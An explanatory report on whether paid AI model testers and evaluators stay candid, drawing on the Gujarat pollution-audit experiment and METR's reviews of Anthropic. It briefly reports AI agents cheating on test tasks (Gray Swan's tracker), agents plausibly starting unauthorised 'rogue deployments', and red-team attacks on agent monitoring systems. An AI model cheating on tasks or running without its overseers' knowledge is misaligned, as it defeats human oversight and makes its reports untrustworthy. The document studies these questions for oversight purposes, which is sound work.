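A safe harbour doesn't release a hired tester from an NDA. But it makes the NDA less effective at hiding flaws in released models, because independent researchers can find and publish the same flaws. This doesn't apply to flaws that exist only in unreleased versions.

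### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws can override an NDA. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using a contract to silence certain employees. Those employees may tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act.

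The law gives paid external red teams little protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but many red teamers are independent contractors or work for another firm. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biological weapons jailbreak might meet that standard, but a finding that a model gives unfair hiring advice wouldn't.

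The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff and volunteers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A tester still needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law, and a jailbreak alone may not be a breach. The directive mainly protects reports made within the organisation or to the authorities, and protects going to the press only in limited circumstances. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI also promise to protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

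Neither law would have helped Labenz much, even if today's versions had been in force in 2022. He was an unpaid volunteer in the US, and the weak safeguards and unanswered questions that worried him were not illegal.

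## Does being chosen and paid by the company make testers less candid?

A tester who is free to publish a finding may still hold back, because the company decides whether to hire them again. The pressure depends on the job. An assessor who judges whether a model is safe may please the company more by finding little, while a red teamer looks good by finding many flaws and so is tempted to exaggerate.

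Exaggeration is usually easier to correct than understatement, because nobody can check a flaw that a report leaves out. When Anthropic dismissed all 11 of Trajectory Labs' "candidate breaks" of Fable 5.1, it could read the transcript of each one.

A testing firm can have reasons both to be candid and to soften its findings. The company's security staff want to hear about every weakness before a launch, but at the launch the company would like to announce that outside experts found nothing serious. A firm that hopes for more work could therefore be blunt in its private report and accept milder wording in the public summary.

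### Ties besides the fee

A candid tester can lose future contracts, early access that only the company can give, and free use of the company's models, which can be worth a lot to a small research group. A young researcher may also hope for a job at the company, and a former employee may still own its shares.

Personal ties are common too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that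 the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluate models. This explains why the ties exist but doesn't show that they are harmless.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for disclosing this, but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Neither Curi nor Gyges shows that anyone softened a report because of such a tie.

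### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays them comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

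The rules included safeguards. An auditing firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

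The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
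- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 55.7% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limit, compared with 84.5% of the readings the auditors had reported. The difference, 28.8 percentage points, measures how often auditors falsely reported that a plant was complying. The table compares this difference under the two systems.

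| Pollutants | False compliance, old system (points) | False compliance, reformed system (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air | 31.1 | −3.4 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figure for air is negative because auditors reported slightly fewer compliant readings than the engineers did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

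Auditors under the old system seem to have invented numbers that would attract little attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the engineers' readings. Auditors under the reform still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

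Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, it still reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors. The reformed plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

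### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment stopped plants from dismissing an auditor over a bad report. The repeat visits made false readings riskier, and the higher fee covered the cost of real measurements. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't come from the randomised comparison.

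They argue that each part depended on the others. With higher pay alone, auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. With repeat visits alone, auditors known for leniency would still have won customers. Random assignment alone would have failed if the fee didn't cover the work.

The costs support the first of these arguments. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the reform, but measuring properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. An auditor who cared only about money would usually have kept inventing readings unless they feared the repeat visits or wanted the bonus.

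A second trial in Gujarat suggests that checking more often isn't enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme that roughly doubled government inspections of each plant, from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, the plants received more citations for violations but didn't significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers thought this was because punishment was still several steps away from an inspection. Likewise, an AI company could pay for twice as many tests without making its models safer if it faces no penalty for ignoring the results.

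### When the rated company pays the rater

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and many are paid by the borrower. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

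Because both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't come from one agency having safer clients. Different rating methods alone wouldn't explain why the gap widened with the amount of business at stake. The study is still weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the agencies at random. For example, an agency might know its biggest clients better and rate them differently for that reason.

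Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang's 2011 study of one credit rating agency, which rated bundles of debt that banks had divided up and sold to investors. The agency's surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's own staff could see the problem, but they didn't decide the rating. The same could happen at a red-teaming firm if the technical staff think a flaw is serious but a manager who wants the next contract edits the report.

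### How AI testing differs from a plant audit

A plant in Gujarat could measure its own pollution and paid an auditor for a report to give the regulator. An AI company often doesn't know where its model is weak and hires red teamers to find out, so it has a reason to want candid findings, at least in private. The company is most like the Gujarat plant when it hires an assessor to support a public claim that its model is safe.

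Dishonesty is also harder to detect in AI testing. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the numbers. If one red team reports no universal jailbreak and a second team finds one, the second result can show that the first report was wrong, but not whether the first team hid the jailbreak, lacked the skill to find it or ran out of time.

We can therefore infer little about AI from the size of the Gujarat effect, and the 29% figure is not an estimate of how many AI safety findings are false. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same auditors reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone else checked their work.

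### Who pays for AI assessments

OpenAI has promised never to tie an assessor's payment to the findings, which rules out paying for a favourable report, as the Gujarat plants could. But a company could keep that promise by paying in full for an unwelcome report, and then not hire that assessor again.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. Its funders also include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But AI companies give it access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of the models), which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

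Anthropic's own standard of independence, announced in October 2026, is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR easily meets the financial part of the standard. Whether it meets the operational part is less clear, because an organisation that builds its research tools with a company's free tokens depends on that company to some extent.

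Specialist red-teaming firms have the closest commercial ties, because they sell their services to the companies whose models they attack. Government institutes have the weakest ties because taxpayers fund them, but they still need a company's cooperation to study its unreleased models. A government that hopes to attract AI investment may also have reason to soften its criticism.

### Do dependent assessors publish bad news?

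METR has repeatedly published criticism of companies it relies on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

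*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides a more detailed test. Anthropic had claimed that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove any part of it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

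Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors paid for the work. The review shows that an assessor can criticise a company that controls its access, but not whether an assessor paid by the company would have done the same. Anthropic could also tolerate the criticism fairly easily, since the reviewers agreed with its main conclusion.

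METR went further in two reports from November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

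METR itself has given the clearest sign that dependence on AI companies affects what it publishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project. For instance, it gave each company the option to withdraw without public notice, and it didn't often fight over what companies wanted to remove.

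METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful editor would also cut weak, irrelevant claims, so readers can't tell whether METR was biased without knowing whether it cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies. Avoiding comparisons is more of a loss, because readers can't easily find out which company is most careful.

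Gray Swan is closer to a paid tester, because it sells security testing to AI companies. In December 2026, it launched a public tracker showing how often AI agents cheat on tasks in its own tests. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both put money into Gray Swan's October contest. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nevertheless cheated most, in 62.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8%.

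Gray Swan published an embarrassing figure despite the sponsorship, but that is poor evidence of what it, or any similar firm, would publish about a test a client had commissioned. A public tracker also advertises the firm's services, and alarming results make testing look more necessary.

The effect of these ties is hard to measure more precisely. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, and companies took part in 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. No company appears in both groups, so no one can compare what METR writes about the same company with and without its cooperation.

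### Can reputation keep assessors honest?

The usual defence of paid assessment is that an assessor lives by its reputation. If people catch it hiding a serious flaw, its reports become worthless. A simple inequality shows when this works. An assessor who cares only about money gains by softening a report if

Δp × V > q × R,

where Δp is the drop in the chance of another contract if the report is candid, V is the value of that contract, q is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, and R is what the assessor would then lose. Suppose candour lowers the chance of a $500,000 contract by 20 percentage points, and exposure would cost $2 million in other work (all invented figures). Candour then costs $100,000 on average, so softening pays if the chance of exposure is below 5%.

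The Gujarat reform changed both sides of this inequality. Random assignment brought Δp close to zero, and the repeat visits raised q. In AI, q varies a lot. If an assessor hides a jailbreak that still works after launch, thousands of people may find it within weeks. If an assessor softens a judgement about a company's internal models, based on evidence the company won't publish, exposure is much less likely, so reputation protects the public least when nobody else outside the company has seen the evidence.

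An assessor's candour also depends on whose good opinion it needs. Duflo and colleagues note that Gujarat's auditors had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because the plants were their customers. A red-teaming firm's customers are AI companies. Some of them want a tough tester, but a company that mainly wants a reassuring sentence for its system card will prefer a lenient one. METR has more reason to build a reputation for candour, because its donors pay for independence.

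Defenders of paid assessment also argue that unpaid work doesn't last. An evaluation organisation has to compete with AI companies for staff, and donors can lose interest. Donors can support at least one large organisation for now, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But they may not fund dozens of red teams for every launch, or pay for less dramatic work, such as testing a chatbot's legal advice in Swahili.

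Donors can also introduce bias. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. If an assessor's donors believe AI is very dangerous, a reassuring report might disappoint them. METR has repeatedly agreed that current risks are low, which is evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

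### Changing who chooses and pays

The most direct remedy would be to copy Gujarat by having AI companies pay into a central fund and an independent body choose the assessors and pay them from it. Contributions would have to be compulsory or hard to withdraw. If four companies each supply a quarter of the money and any of them can leave, an assessor who angers one of them puts a quarter of the fund at risk. The fund would also have to pay enough for thorough work, as Gujarat's did when it nearly doubled the usual fee.

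Random assignment would be harder in AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 auditing firms were working, all certified to do the same job. Few organisations can test a leading model's knowledge of biological weapons, and each would need security checks before getting access to the model. But choosing at random among even three approved organisations would stop the company from picking the most lenient. The company would lose some of the benefit of testers who know its safeguards well, so a reasonable compromise would be to use one returning firm and one chosen at random.

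Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, according to Curi. Rivals would have no reason to be lenient, but they could be tempted to exaggerate flaws. Some people also think the companies compete too fiercely to agree to this.

Paying assessors from a fund or choosing them by a draw doesn't give them the right to enter. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR's published criticism has given the public information it would otherwise lack. The objection about authority is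 sound, though, and changing who pays wouldn't answer it.

### Checking the testers

A company or regulator can also test the testers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For an AI model, a trusted outsider could weaken some safeguards in the version that testers receive. If the testers report six of ten planted flaws and nine real ones, a rough estimate is that the model has 15 real flaws (9 ÷ 0.6) and they missed six.

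The estimate depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Testers could also fail to report a flaw because they lack skill rather than candour. Records of their sessions would help to show which. If a tester triggered a planted flaw, saw the dangerous answer and left it out of the report, lack of skill is a less likely explanation. The company shouldn't plant the flaws itself, because it could then choose easy ones to make its testers look thorough.

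Repeat tests would be simpler. In a random fifth of all assessments, as in Gujarat, a second team could test the same version of the model for the same number of hours. One disagreement would prove little, but if a firm regularly missed flaws that others found quickly, buyers and the public would learn something useful about it. A bonus for accuracy would be riskier than in Gujarat because there is no true reading to compare against, so it might just reward testers for agreeing with each other.

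### Disclosure and independence rules

Disclosure is easier than any of these reforms, and METR already practises it. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In the spring 2026 pilot, METR noted removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By November, it had gained the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing from the report on AI research at Anthropic.

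Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and readers can't easily tell how much to discount a report because its author shares an office with the company's staff. Some conflicts are simple enough to ban. An assessor could bar people from leading work on a company if they own shares in it, recently worked there or have a spouse who works there. In a small field this would exclude some of the best-qualified people from leading the work, though they could still advise on technical questions.

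An evaluator could have all the time and access that the EU's code of practice calls for and still get most of its income from the company whose model it tests, so access rules also need a test of independence. Anthropic's ban on shares and financial dependence is a good start, but Anthropic decides which evaluators comply.

Going further has proved difficult in accounting, even after a scandal. In 2002, the United States put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that could investigate and fine them. Three former heads of its financial regulator also supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to be paid upfront, so that a fee couldn't depend on the rating. OpenAI's promise to its assessors does much the same.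 At the time of their 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.
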